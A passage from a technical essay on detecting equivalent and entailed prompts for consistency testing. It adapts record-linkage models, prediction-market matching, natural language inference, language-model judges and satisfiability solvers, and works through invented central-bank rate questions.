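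That result depends on having the right probabilities, and the independence assumption often makes them wrong. Dasylva and colleagues, most of whom work at Statistics Canada, give the example of first names and surnames, which are not independent in real populations. Splink is a widely used program for this model, and in *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* its developers warn about pairs of fields like city and postcode. Two records with the same postcode nearly always have the same city, so adding both weights counts one piece of evidence twice. Models that allow for such dependence exist, but Dasylva and colleagues report that only a handful of studies in fifty years had applied them successfully without labelled pairs.

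### Two prompts as records

To apply the model to prompts, we can describe each prompt by its subject, event, deadline and polarity (whether "yes" means that the event happens or that it doesn't). For example, prompt A is about a rate rise at the June 2027 meeting, and prompt E is about a rise by the end of that month. A entails E but is not equivalent to it, because an earlier rise would make E true even if A were false. The values of m and u in the table are invented for illustration.

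| Field | m | u | A and E | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.95 | 0.05 | Agree | +4.25 |
| Event | 0.90 | 0.10 | Agree | +3.17 |
| Polarity | 0.98 | 0.50 | Agree | +0.97 |
| Deadline | 0.95 | 0.10 | Differ | −4.17 |
| Total | | | | +4.22 |

A total of 4.22 multiplies the odds of equivalence by about 18.6. If one candidate pair is equivalent for every ten that are not, the odds rise from 1:10 to about 1.9:1, a probability of 65%. A cautious evaluator would set the upper threshold well above 65% and send this pair to a person. A program that links every pair above 50% would link this one falsely.

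The model goes wrong here because it adds the weights, so agreement on three fields can outweigh a difference that makes the prompts logically inequivalent. Adding makes sense for records about people, because a clerk may mistype a date of birth and make two records of the same person disagree. Setting m = 0.95 for the deadline similarly means that 5% of equivalent pairs have different deadlines. But if two prompts really do have different deadlines and the deadline affects the answer, they aren't equivalent, however many other fields agree. In that case m should be 1, which gives a disagreement a weight of minus infinity.

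An evaluator can reject any pair with different deadlines. The program must first convert the deadlines to a common form, because "before 2031" and "by December 31, 2030" mean the same thing but don't match as text. If it misreads one of the deadlines in an equivalent pair, it will wrongly reject the pair.

The same fault is worse for opposites. Prompt D, the negation of A, is about whether the bank will hold or cut its rate at the June meeting. It agrees with A on subject, event and deadline, and differs only in polarity, which has a weight of −4.64. The total is +6.02, or a probability of 87%, so the model gives D a higher probability of matching A than it gives E.

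Even as a measure of similarity, the 65% for A and E depends heavily on its assumptions. Most questions about a central bank are about interest rates, so two unrelated prompts that share the subject will often share the event too. If this happens half the time, agreement on the event adds 0.85 instead of 3.17, and the probability falls to 27%. The prior matters just as much. If the evaluator has already blocked on subject, every candidate pair agrees on it, so that agreement should add nothing. With the same prior odds of 1 to 10, the probability is then 9%.

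Without blocking, the prior probability that a pair is equivalent is tiny. Gebele and Matthes found 6,709 equivalent pairs among 102,275 prediction-market events, or about one in every 780,000 possible pairs. At that prior, a pair that agrees on all four fields would still have only a 0.4% chance of being equivalent. Four coarse fields are not enough to pick out a prompt's equivalents from a large pool, so the evaluator needs either finer fields or a step that uses the whole text.

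### Matching prediction markets

Gebele and Matthes used such a system at full scale. They wanted to know whether contracts on the same event trade at different prices on different exchanges, so they first had to find contracts that covered the same event. Their pool covered ten platforms from 2018 to August 2025.

They first kept only pairs whose two events came from different platforms, fell into the same one of twenty categories assigned by a language model, and had overlapping trading periods. This left about 10,000 candidates for each event. Requiring only an overlap keeps pairs with different deadlines, which Saguillo and colleagues' rule would drop.

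The next step was retrieval by embedding. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, here 3,072, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each event, Gebele and Matthes embedded the title, description, possible outcomes and available resolution details, and kept the 20 nearest neighbours, which cut the pool to at most two million pairs. Equivalent pairs were closest together on average, pairs in a subset relation were only slightly further apart, and unrelated pairs were much further apart. Distance was therefore good for finding candidates but not for distinguishing equivalence from entailment.

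A language model then checked the remaining pairs in two passes. The first pass removed clearly incompatible pairs. In the second, the model compared the outcomes in which each contract would resolve yes, using one prompt to check for equivalence and another to check for subsets. The whole process used about 200 million tokens. Reading all five billion pairs would have taken 500 billion tokens, even at only 100 tokens per pair.

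About 6% of the events had a related event on another platform. The system identified 1,501 groups of equivalent contracts and 1,645 groups linked by 6,421 subset relations. A consistency test needs these separate labels because equivalent contracts should have equal forecasts, while a subset relation requires only that the forecast for the narrower contract not exceed the forecast for the broader one.

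In the 2024 US presidential election, several exchanges offered a contract on a Trump win, but Polymarket paid out when the major news networks called the race, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. Gebele and Matthes treat Kalshi's contract as a subset of Polymarket's, since a candidate could win the call and never take office. They concede in a footnote that the reverse is also conceivable, because the networks could call the race for the wrong candidate. The claim that Kalshi's contract is no more likely to pay out than Polymarket's therefore assumes that the networks call the race correctly. This assumption is mild, but an evaluator should record it with the link.

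The filters kept every validated relation, and the 20 nearest neighbours contained 99.9% of the verified equivalent and subset pairs. This recall is measured only against relations that the system itself had found and verified. If two equivalent contracts were put in different categories, or if the language model failed to recognise them as equivalent, the pair would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The 99.9% figure therefore shows that searching beyond 20 neighbours would have added little to what the system could already recognise, not that the system found 99.9% of all equivalent pairs. Gebele and Matthes say that most of the remaining errors are missed relations.

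They also report that the language model brought the false-positive rate below 2%. Link precision, p, depends on what this is a percentage of. If fewer than 2% of the accepted links are wrong, p is above 0.98. But a false-positive rate more often means the share of unrelated pairs that a system accepts. Suppose the last pass received 10,000 related pairs and 50,000 unrelated ones, and accepted all the related pairs and 2% of the unrelated ones. It would make 1,000 false links, and p would be 0.91.

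To validate the system, one annotator labelled a sample of 1,000 candidate pairs and agreed with it almost perfectly. Nearly all of those pairs were unrelated, so this mainly shows that the system seldom reports relations that don't exist. One annotator also labelled 1,000 harder pairs from the last stage, with a kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Each sample had only one annotator, so the kappa presumably compares that person with the system. It can't show whether two people would agree, and it counts mistakes shared by the annotator and the system as agreement, such as the one about the two New York weather stations.

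Saguillo and colleagues had much more trouble with a similar task. They gave a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, all 46,360 pairs of 305 Polymarket markets about the 2024 US elections and asked it to list the combinations of outcomes that could occur together. It labelled 1,576 pairs as dependent. A program then checked whether the listed combinations fitted the strict relation needed for a guaranteed profit, and 374 pairs passed. The researchers read those 374 pairs and confirmed only 13.

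Most of the rejected pairs had some weaker connection. For example, winning a swing state makes winning the presidency more likely, but neither result entails the other. In other cases, the model confused different election results, such as the popular vote and the electoral vote. Another 4,727 pairs, about 10%, produced no usable output, so any true relations among them were lost. The model is old and small by today's standards, and the relation was stricter than the one Gebele and Matthes looked for, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they do show that the outcome depends heavily on the final check when nearly all the pairs share a topic.

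### How well newer matchers work

Researchers have also tested language models against the classical programs on ordinary record linkage. They usually report F1, which combines precision (p) and recall (r) as 2pr/(p + r). For example, a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.75 give an F1 of 0.79.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) compares four programs. fastLink and Splink use the Fellegi-Sunter model. fuzzylink uses a large language model, here GPT-5.2, to label some of the pairs and learns from those labels. EnsembleLink, Dasanaike's own method, needs no labelled pairs for training. It retrieves 30 candidates by embedding and 30 by shared strings of letters, because embeddings can connect "OKC" with "Oklahoma City" while shared letters catch misspellings like "Montegomery". Several scorers then rate each candidate, and those that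 agree more often with the consensus get more weight. The table gives F1 in percent and includes two versions of fuzzylink, one that learned from separate data and one whose language model labelled pairs from the test itself.

| Task | EnsembleLink | fuzzylink, separate data | fuzzylink, test data | fastLink | Splink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who moved house | 97.5 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
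| Products across full catalogues | 67.1 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 40.9 | 38.2 |
| Names in six languages to English | 75.9 | 49.3 | 66.6 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Job descriptions to standard titles | 53.9 | 40.1 | 65.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Summaries of bills to their texts | 94.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wikipedia articles in six languages to English | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The classical programs do as well as the new ones on voter records, which have clean fields for name and year of birth, but they find almost no matches among paragraphs because their measures of string similarity rate nearly all long texts as equally different. Splink's developers say in their documentation that they did not design it for a single column of free text. A forecasting question with a page of resolution rules is much more like a paragraph than a voter record, so an evaluator who wants to use the classical model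 would first have to extract fields from the text, and errors in that step would carry over into the links.

These programs are scored on finding texts about the same thing, so their high scores on paragraphs don't mean that they can find equivalent prompts. A Chinese and an English article about the same golfer count as a correct match even if they report different facts. Prompts A to E are all about the same thing, but only A and B are equivalent.

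Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, measured the word overlap between two product names by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both, and linked pairs that scored above 0.2. This reached an F1 of 0.950 on a set of 2,194 pairs, against 0.948 for GPT-4o-mini. But the non-matching pairs in that set were random, so most were easy to reject. For our prompts, the same measure gives 0.53 for A and its true equivalent B, 0.67 for A with either C or E, and 0.73 for A and its opposite D. The only equivalent pair gets the lowest score, and Shrestha's threshold would link all four pairs. A matcher for prompts therefore needs to be tested on near misses such as C, D and E.

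The share of true matches in the test set also affects the F1 score. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) provides 755,540 labelled pairs of records on people and organisations from sanctions lists and related sources. An existing rule-based matcher scored an F1 of 91.3% and GPT-4o scored 99.0%. However, 77% of the pairs are matches, so a program that always answered "same" would score 87%. About a third of the pairs are automatic merges with no negative cases.

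In a pool of prompts, most candidate pairs are not equivalent. In the sanctions data, GPT-4o found 99.1% of the matching pairs but also wrongly matched about 3.9% of the non-matching ones. At those error rates, if a pool had ten non-equivalent pairs for every equivalent one, only about 72% of the pairs GPT-4o matched would be equivalent.

Programs that look for the best partner for each record carry a similar risk, because they may link records that have no partner. In Dasanaike's results, EnsembleLink linked 73% of the products that had no counterpart in the other product table, compared with 3% for the version of fuzzylink that labelled test data. Most prompts in a large pool will have no equivalent, so the program must be able to return no match. It must also be able to return several, because a popular question can be worded in many ways.

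### When a missing detail changes the question

Smith and colleagues describe two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name but different identity numbers and fathers' names. The rule-based matcher still gave their records a score of 0.98. To avoid such errors, the researchers prompt language models to look for conflicts between records and to treat missing fields as normal, not as evidence of a difference. If a model finds no conflict, it should answer "same".

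It is sensible to match records about people even when one list omits a date of birth, because the person is still the same. But a prompt's wording and stated rules determine what it asks, so leaving out a qualifier usually produces a different question. For example, "Will the central bank raise its policy rate?" is a broader question than "Will the central bank raise its policy rate by at least half a percentage point?"

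The instruction to answer "same" unless two statements conflict fails for one-way entailment in general. If one statement entails another and can be true at all, both can be true together, so they don't conflict. For example, a half-point rise in June doesn't contradict a rise in June, which doesn't contradict a rise by the end of June. A matcher that applied the instruction literally would therefore wrongly label all such pairs equivalent. These studies didn't measure how often this happens with prompts.

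Smith and colleagues found that language models sometimes rejected true matches because two dates differed by one day, which in sanctions data is often a typing error. In a pair of forecasting questions, a one-day difference may change the answer, so rejecting the match could be correct.

Gebele and Matthes use a milder version of the rule. They prompt the model to give events "the benefit of the doubt" when details are missing and to assume standard conventions, unless the missing detail would realistically change the result. This is often right, since most people would read "the Senate" in a question about American elections as the US Senate. But the model has to judge which details could realistically change the result, and it treats a question that names a data source as equivalent to one that doesn't if the source seems unlikely to matter.

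The same prompt allows two questions to count as equivalent even if their sets of outcomes differ. For example, a question on whether a named candidate will win can be equivalent to "Who will win?" if that candidate is one of the options. This works for Gebele and Matthes because they compare the prices of individual outcomes. A consistency test would have to compare the forecast for the first question with the forecast for that candidate in the second.

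For prompts, a safer instruction is to treat a missing qualifier as a difference unless a stated assumption supplies it, and to save that assumption with the link. This will miss some links that a looser matcher would make.

### From links to clusters

Equivalence is transitive: if P is equivalent to Q, and Q to R, then P is equivalent to R. Programs use this to form clusters. The simplest method groups all prompts connected by a chain of links and treats every pair in the group as equivalent. This can recover pairs that the matcher missed, but one wrong link can also cause many other pairs to be wrongly treated as equivalent.

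Suppose a pool contains five wordings of A and four wordings of E. A matcher correctly links every pair within each group, giving 10 + 6 = 16 correct links, but also links one wording of A to one wording of E. Its precision is 16/17, or 0.94. Joining all linked prompts into clusters then produces a single cluster of nine prompts and 36 pairs, 20 of which combine an A with an E, so precision falls to 16/36, or 0.44. In general, one false link between clusters of a and b prompts creates a × b false pairs.

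*Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) shows the same thing with three records of restaurants called Sakura Sushi. The matcher never compares the first with the third, but it links both to the second, so a restaurant in Portland is merged with one in Seattle. On the study's datasets, chaining was safe when the matcher's precision was above 0.9 and created huge false clusters when it was below 0.5. The example with nine prompts shows why precision above 0.9 doesn't guarantee that chaining is safe. The risk depends heavily on cluster size, and in a pool of forecasting questions the most popular events will have the largest clusters.

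There are several ways to limit the damage:

- *Entity Resolution in Practice* recommends comparing records across two clusters before merging them, and stopping if a single comparison shows a conflict.
- Correlation clustering, which *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) reviews, looks for the grouping that best respects both the matcher's links and its rejections. Finding the best grouping is too slow for large pools, so programs use approximations.
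- *TransClean* (2025) takes the pairs that a chain implies and asks the matcher about them directly. If the matcher rejects many of them, some link in the chain is probably false, and people can spend their time checking there.
- *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) splits groups where the links are thin. Two dense clusters with a single link between them probably belong to different people. This can also cut a true link if it is the only one that a record has.

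When applied to prompts, the last method may discard an unusual wording of a question that has only one link to the others because the matcher failed to recognise the rest. Such a wording is one of the most useful tests of whether a model's answer depends on phrasing.

Assumptions also add up along a chain. A is equivalent to B if the bank has only one meeting in June. C, which asks about a rise of at least half a point, is equivalent to A if the bank moves only in half-point steps. B is therefore equivalent to C only for someone who accepts both assumptions. Each link in a long chain may look reasonable on its own, even though nobody would accept all the assumptions needed to make the two ends equivalent. An evaluator who saves the assumptions with each link can combine them along the chain and check whether they are acceptable together.

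Entailment is transitive too, but only in one direction. C entails A and A entails E, so C entails E. Gebele and Matthes found that subset relations often form a hub with spokes, in which several stricter contracts each entail one broader contract. The stricter contracts need not entail one another. For example, a rise of exactly a quarter point and a rise of at least half a point both entail A, but they can't both happen. A program that ignored the direction of the links would put all three prompts in one cluster and require equal forecasts for them.

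## Testing pairs with natural language inference and model judges

Blocking and embeddings cut a pool down to pairs of prompts about the same subject. An evaluator still has to separate A and B, which are equivalent, from A and E, which are not, and the distance between embeddings is a poor guide. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) had a model replace the key fact in each of 1,000 correct answers. For example, it changed the author of *The Origin of Species* from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. An ordinary sentence encoder gave the contradictory pairs of original and altered answers an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum.

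Natural language inference (NLI) is a narrower test. It classifies whether one text follows from another.

### Turning prompts into statements

An NLI classifier takes two texts in a fixed order, a premise and a hypothesis. It returns three probabilities, which add up to one, for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). It learns from sentence pairs that people have labelled, so its outputs roughly match what a reader would infer, which can be looser than strict logic.

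A question can't serve as a premise or a hypothesis, because it is neither true nor false. The evaluator therefore replaces each yes/no question with the statement that a "yes" answer would assert. A becomes "The central bank will raise its policy rate at its June 2027 meeting", and D becomes "The central bank will hold or cut its policy rate at its June 2027 meeting". This also accounts for polarity, because the two statements can't both be true, even though the original questions divide the possibilities in the same way.

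The rewriting can introduce errors. The SpaceX question described earlier gives its real deadline only in the body, so a statement based on the title would have the wrong deadline. "Which party will win the Senate?" can't be answered "yes" or "no", so the evaluator has to compare its possible answers one by one. An instruction such as "Summarise this report" makes no claim. The evaluator could rewrite it as "The user wants a summary of this report", but none of the studies discussed here tests how well a classifier handles such descriptions.

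Some evidence suggests that skipping this step would be a mistake. Hoche and colleagues also compared full-sentence answers such as "The capital of France is Paris." with the bare answer, "Paris". Both are correct, but NLI classifiers gave such pairs an average score of only 0.27. Like a question, a bare name asserts nothing on its own. The experiment used answers, so it doesn't show how classifiers would score raw questions, but it shows that a classifier can mistake a difference in form for a difference in meaning.

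### Testing both directions

The table shows what a correct classifier must return for the five central bank prompts after they are rewritten as statements. The assumptions are the same as before.

| Premise | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Hypothesis D | Hypothesis E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |
| B | Entailment | – | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |
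| C | Entailment | Entailment | – | Contradiction | Entailment |
| D | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | – | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | – |

Only A and B entail each other. Bidirectional entailment is a test that calls two texts equivalent if each entails the other. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, turn it into a single score for a text x and its rewording x′:

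M(x, x′) = min( P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x) ).

They accept the pair if M, the minimum of the two probabilities, is above a threshold τ. Using the minimum matters for pairs like C and A, where one probability should be high and the other low, because their average might still exceed τ.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) require the label "entailment" in both directions to count two texts as equivalent. If the classifier picks its most probable label, entailment must have a probability of at least one third in each direction, because the largest of three probabilities that add up to one can't be smaller.

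Both rules discard information that a consistency test could use. A and E fail both rules, but A entails E, so the pair can still be used to test whether F(A) ≤ F(E). An evaluator who saves both probabilities can keep the pair as an entailment pair.

The three labels also don't distinguish between some constraints. D contradicts both A and C. If the meeting takes place, either A or D must be true, so their forecasts should add up to one. But a quarter-point rise makes both C and D false, so their forecasts only have to add up to one or less. The evaluator can tell these cases apart by negating one statement and running the classifier again. The negation of A, "The bank will not raise its rate in June," entails D, while the negation of C, "The bank will not raise its rate by at least half a point in June," doesn't. The same method finds the constraint between D and E, which are neutral in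 both directions even though at least one of them must be true, because the negation of D entails E.

### A gate checked against human judgement

Chen and Besenk used their score to decide which pairs count in a test. They studied small language models trained to sort film reviews by sentiment, news stories by topic, and software issue reports by type. They took texts that a model had classified correctly, edited them, and counted how often the prediction changed. A program made some of the edits by deleting a word or inserting a misleading one. The language model gpt-oss-20b made others by softening a word or adding a distraction. To choose which word to change, they masked each word in turn and measured how far the prediction moved. The test assumes that the original and edited texts deserve the same label.

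A small natural language inference classifier scored each pair, and one filter kept the pairs with M above 0.08. Another filter rejected edits that made the text much less fluent, which it measured by comparing how well GPT-2, an older language model, predicted the text before and after the edit.

A threshold of 0.08 is very low, since a pair can pass even if the classifier assigns a probability below 10% to one text entailing the other. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and scores 0.65. The original doesn't entail that the perspective is terrible, and the edit may well change the sentiment.

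The way Chen and Besenk chose the threshold is also a problem. They plotted how many prediction changes remained at each possible threshold, saw the number drop sharply between 0 and 0.1, and used an algorithm that finds bends in curves to choose 0.08. The threshold therefore depends partly on the tested models' answers, which are irrelevant to whether two texts are equivalent. Chen and Besenk acknowledge that this could bias the results, and they used one threshold for every model and dataset to limit the bias. It would be safer to have people label a sample of pairs without seeing any model's answers, and to choose the threshold from those labels.

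They did compare the finished gate with human judgement. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the task, the original label and both texts, and said whether the edit preserved the label and read naturally. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50. The sample contained 383 pairs, and the published counts for the NLI gate cover 297 of them:

| | Label preserved | Label changed | Total |
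|---|---|---|---|
| Gate accepted | 179 | 10 | 189 |
| Gate rejected | 66 | 42 | 108 |
| Total | 245 | 52 | 297 |

Link precision is 179/189, or 94.7%, and recall is 179/245, or 73.1%.

The column labels for false positives and false negatives in the paper's table are almost certainly swapped. The table lists 66 false positives and 10 false negatives for the NLI gate, which would make its precision 179/245, or 73.1%, but the paper states 94.7%. The fluency filter's stated precision of 76.0% is also correct only if the labels are switched. The text describes the NLI gate as conservative, which fits 66 wrong rejections and 10 wrong acceptances.

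The gate raised the share of edits that preserved the label from 82.5% to about 94.7%. It removed 42 of the 52 invalid edits but also 66 of the 245 valid ones, so 61% of the edits it rejected were valid.

The gate's 94.7% precision would not carry over to a pool of found pairs. Precision was high in the study largely because most of the edits were valid. The gate accepted 73% of the valid pairs and 19% of the invalid ones. At those rates, in a pool with ten non-equivalent pairs for every equivalent one, only about 28% of the accepted pairs would be equivalent.

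The workers also judged whether the label stayed the same, a weaker condition than logical equivalence. Changing "superb" to "good" keeps a review positive, but "good" doesn't entail "superb". The audit also sampled from all accepted edits, not only those that changed a prediction. A model ought to change its prediction when the correct label changes, so invalid edits are probably more common among the edits that changed a prediction than among all accepted edits.

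Filtering can greatly change a test's result. When a program deleted the most influential word from film reviews, the model DistilBERT changed its prediction in 17.57% of cases. After both filters, the rate was 1.71%, so filtering removed at least nine in ten of the apparent failures. Chen and Besenk conclude that unfiltered edits make models look far more brittle than they are. That is plausible here because the most influential word in a review often expresses the opinion, so deleting it can remove the sentiment.

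But the size of the drop doesn't show how many of the failures were false. Across all three tasks, people judged that 73.7% of the edits made by deletion preserved the label, but that only 43.5% read fluently. The fluency filter may therefore account for much of the drop, and the NLI gate also rejects some valid edits. The filters made much less difference with gentler edits. When gpt-oss-20b softened words in software issue reports, DistilBERT's rate fell only from 11.08% to 8.48%.

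### Evidence from comparing answers

Researchers have used bidirectional entailment more often on answers than on prompts. They ask a model the same question many times and group the answers that mean the same thing, because many different meanings suggest that the model is unsure. These studies show how well entailment classifiers recognise equivalent short statements, but not how well they recognise equivalent prompts.

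McCabe and colleagues used 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and a person grouped the answers by meaning. The researchers then grouped the answers automatically, once with an NLI classifier and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with the person.

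| Questions | NLI classifier | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers had several meanings | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| All answers meant the same | 0.89 | 0.80 |

When all the answers to a question mean the same thing, every disagreement with the human grouping is a pair of equivalent answers that the classifier or judge failed to match. The classifier missed 11% of these pairs and the judge missed 20%. Only one person grouped the answers, so some of the disagreements may be that person's mistakes.

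*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller, more favourable audit, which found the grouping 94% accurate on 100 questions with ten answers each. Most errors were again missed links, usually between long-winded refusals that all meant "I don't know". Claude 4.5 made the initial judgements and people then reviewed them. This is weaker evidence than independent labels because a reviewer may accept a plausible but wrong judgement.

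NLI classifiers also make false links. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) replaced exact matching of short answers with a small NLI classifier, then audited 200 pairs that the classifier had merged and found that 8% were clearly wrong. Precision was therefore at most 92%. Because the audit covered only merged pairs, it doesn't show how many true pairs the classifier missed. Switching to NLI also made every method that relied on agreement between answers slightly worse at detecting wrong answers.

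Hoche and colleagues found that NLI performed much worse when the answers differed in length. They sampled 20 answers to each question, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest, such as "It is Paris." with "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Across 1,000 such pairs, the average NLI score was only 0.29. A pair that scored 0.29 in its weaker direction would pass Chen and Besenk's threshold of 0.08 but fail a rule that requires entailment to be the most probable label.

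These results are compatible. Hoche and colleagues chose pairs that differed as much as possible in length, while the other three studies used questions or prompts that called for short answers. NLI seems to work reasonably well on short statements of similar form and badly when one statement is much longer than the other. Such differences in length will be common in a pool of forecasting questions, where one question may be a single line and another may have a page of rules.

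### Why extra detail blocks one direction

Some of these low scores are correct. Suppose the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles Darwin wrote it and published it in 1859" entails "Charles Darwin wrote it", but the shorter answer doesn't entail the date. Both give the same answer to the question, but they aren't equivalent statements. In the Paris pair, the longer answer adds no fact once it's clear what "it" refers to, so a low score there is a mistake.

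The question determines which details matter when we compare answers. Hoche and colleagues therefore trained an encoder that processes the question together with each answer. In 120 of 126 cases, scores based on comparing answers detected wrong answers better when they used this encoder instead of the usual comparison methods.

Strictness about detail is more useful for prompts than for answers, because prompts have no outer question to determine which details we can ignore. C adds "by at least half a percentage point" to A, and that detail changes the correct answer, so a classifier should not label A as entailing C.

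A strict test of equivalence still misses pairs that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the task. Chen and Besenk report that deleting "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed a model's prediction of its topic. The model was inconsistent, since the agency has no bearing on the topic. But the shorter headline doesn't entail that the story came from AFP, so a strict test would discard the pair.

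An evaluator can reduce this problem by preparing the texts before comparing them. If one prompt defines the policy rate or summarises recent news and the other doesn't, the evaluator can add the same background to both. If a prompt contains a page of rules, the evaluator can extract the conditions that determine the answer.

The evaluator can include assumptions J in the premise by testing whether x and J together entail x′, and whether x′ and J together entail x. For example, A entails C under the assumption that the bank moves only in half-point steps.

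### Negation, quantities and dates

A good average score can hide errors on the small words that matter most, such as "not", "every", "at least" and "before". The NLI studies above don't report separate error rates for these words. In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) noted that claims with quantifiers, such as "all" and "some", were comparatively difficult for ChatGPT 3.5 and 4. Those models are long out of date, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

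Evaluators can test their own classifier or judge on pairs whose relation is known from the way they were written:

| Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Correct relation |
|---|---|---|
| The bank will not raise its rate in June. | The bank will raise its rate in June. | Opposites |
| The bank will raise its rate at every meeting in 2027. | The bank will raise its rate at some meeting in 2027. | 1 entails 2, if there is a meeting |
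| The bank will raise its rate by more than half a point. | The bank will raise its rate by at least half a point. | 1 entails 2 |
| The bank will raise its rate before June 30. | The bank will raise its rate by June 30. | 1 entails 2 |
| The bank will raise its rate by 25 basis points. | The bank will raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point. | Equivalent |

Testing a few dozen pairs of each type would show whether the errors cluster in one type. If a classifier confuses "before" with "by", for instance, the evaluator can have a person check every pair that contains a deadline.

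Near misses like these are also useful for training. Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder to push wrong answers away from correct ones, then measured how well its scores detected wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detection was 0.679 before training. It rose to 0.705 when the wrong answers came from other questions, and to 0.759 when they came from the same question. Answers to the same question share a topic and much of their wording, so the encoder had to learn which words gave the answer. By analogy, a matcher for prompts should learn more from pairs like A and C than from pairs of unrelated questions, though this experiment didn't involve prompts.

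For dates and numbers, a simple program may be more reliable than a classifier if its rules suit the purpose. Chejarla's program for comparing answers treats a missing month or day as a wildcard, so "2000" matches both January 1, 2000 and February 2, 2000, although these don't match each other. That may be acceptable for checking whether two answers are compatible, but it would falsely link prompts with different deadlines.

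Numerical tolerances have the same weakness. With a tolerance of 5%, a threshold of 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108, but 100 doesn't match 108. If a program builds clusters from such matches, the result can depend on the order in which it reads the prompts. For prompts, it is safer to convert units and then require an exact match, as with deadlines.

### Asking a language model to judge

A general language model can also act as the judge. Unlike an NLI classifier, it can read questions as written, take in long resolution rules, and explain its verdict. GPT-4o is the judge in Paleka and colleagues' forecasting pipeline, and a language model makes the final check in Gebele and Matthes's system for matching prediction markets.

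The result depends on what the evaluator asks the judge. Huntsman and colleagues had ChatGPT rate pairs of claims from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent), 100 times per pair. Such ratings can't identify equivalent prompts, because claims can be consistent without being equivalent. For example, A, C and E can all be true at once, so every pair among them should get a 10.

In their experiment, a model judge also confused contradiction with a difference in truth value. ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes gave the pair "The theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "The earth is flat" a rating of 0, explaining that the statements were contradictory because the first is true and the second is false. The researchers found no such error in the ChatGPT 4 explanations they checked. A judge of prompts could similarly label two unrelated questions equivalent because the answer to both is yes.

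An evaluator can guard against this by asking the judge to look for a counterexample: "Given these assumptions, is there any possible situation in which the correct answers to these two questions differ?" For A and E, a good judge should describe something like a rise in April followed by no change in June, which a person can check quickly. If the judge finds no counterexample, the prompts may be equivalent, or the judge may have missed one.

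There is no single accuracy figure for such judges. The two prediction-market studies described earlier used different models, candidate pools and relations, and got very different results. For a judge that compares answers, the best figures here are the 0.84 and 0.80 that McCabe and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-mini, which is also old by now.

These studies also don't measure how often a judge's verdict changes when the two prompts swap places. Evaluators can measure this without human labels. Equivalence is symmetric, so a judge that says "same" in one order and "different" in the other must be wrong in one of them. If the verdict flips for a share f of the pairs, at least f/2 of all the verdicts are wrong, so a judge that flips on 10% of pairs has an error rate of at least 5%. The true rate may be much higher, because pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders don't count as flips.

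Accepting a pair only if the judge outputs "same" for both orders of the prompts should raise precision and lower recall. For one-way entailment, the evaluator has to change the order of the prompts while keeping the direction of entailment fixed. One way is to label the prompts X and Y, keep those labels when the order changes, and ask each time whether "yes" to X guarantees "yes" to Y.

A second judge can also help, especially one from a different developer. Chejarla studied eight models on six question-answering tasks and measured how often wrong answers recurred. When the same model answered again with more randomness, it repeated its mistake in 41% to 77% of cases, depending on the task. With a different prompt, it did so in 27% to 55% of cases. A model from another family gave the same wrong answer in 19% to 44% of cases.

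Chejarla also tried accepting an answer only if the original model, the same model with a different prompt, and the model from another family all agreed. This accepted 70.1% of the answers and cut the error rate from 23.6% to 5.4%. The tasks didn't include judging equivalence, but the same approach seems sensible there, with a person judging the pairs on which the models disagree. The judges should also differ from the model under test, which might otherwise share their mistakes.

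### Proving equivalence

If both prompts can be written as formulas, a program can settle the matter by proof. Let φ and ψ be the statements that "yes" would assert, and let J be the background assumptions. The prompts are equivalent given J exactly when

J ∧ [(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)]

has no solution, meaning that J allows no situation in which one statement is true and the other is false. Programs called satisfiability solvers search for such a situation. If they find one, it is a counterexample, and if they establish that none exists, the prompts are equivalent. Huntsman and colleagues note that any problem in propositional logic can be converted efficiently into the standard form that such programs use.

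Comparing the prompts about the central bank also takes some arithmetic. Let x be the change in the policy rate at the June meeting, in percentage points. Then A means x > 0, C means x ≥ 0.5 and D means x ≤ 0. Every value of x that makes C true also makes A true, so C entails A. But x = 0.25 makes A true and C false, so the two aren't equivalent. If J allows only multiples of 0.5, x = 0.25 is ruled out, and A and C become equivalent.

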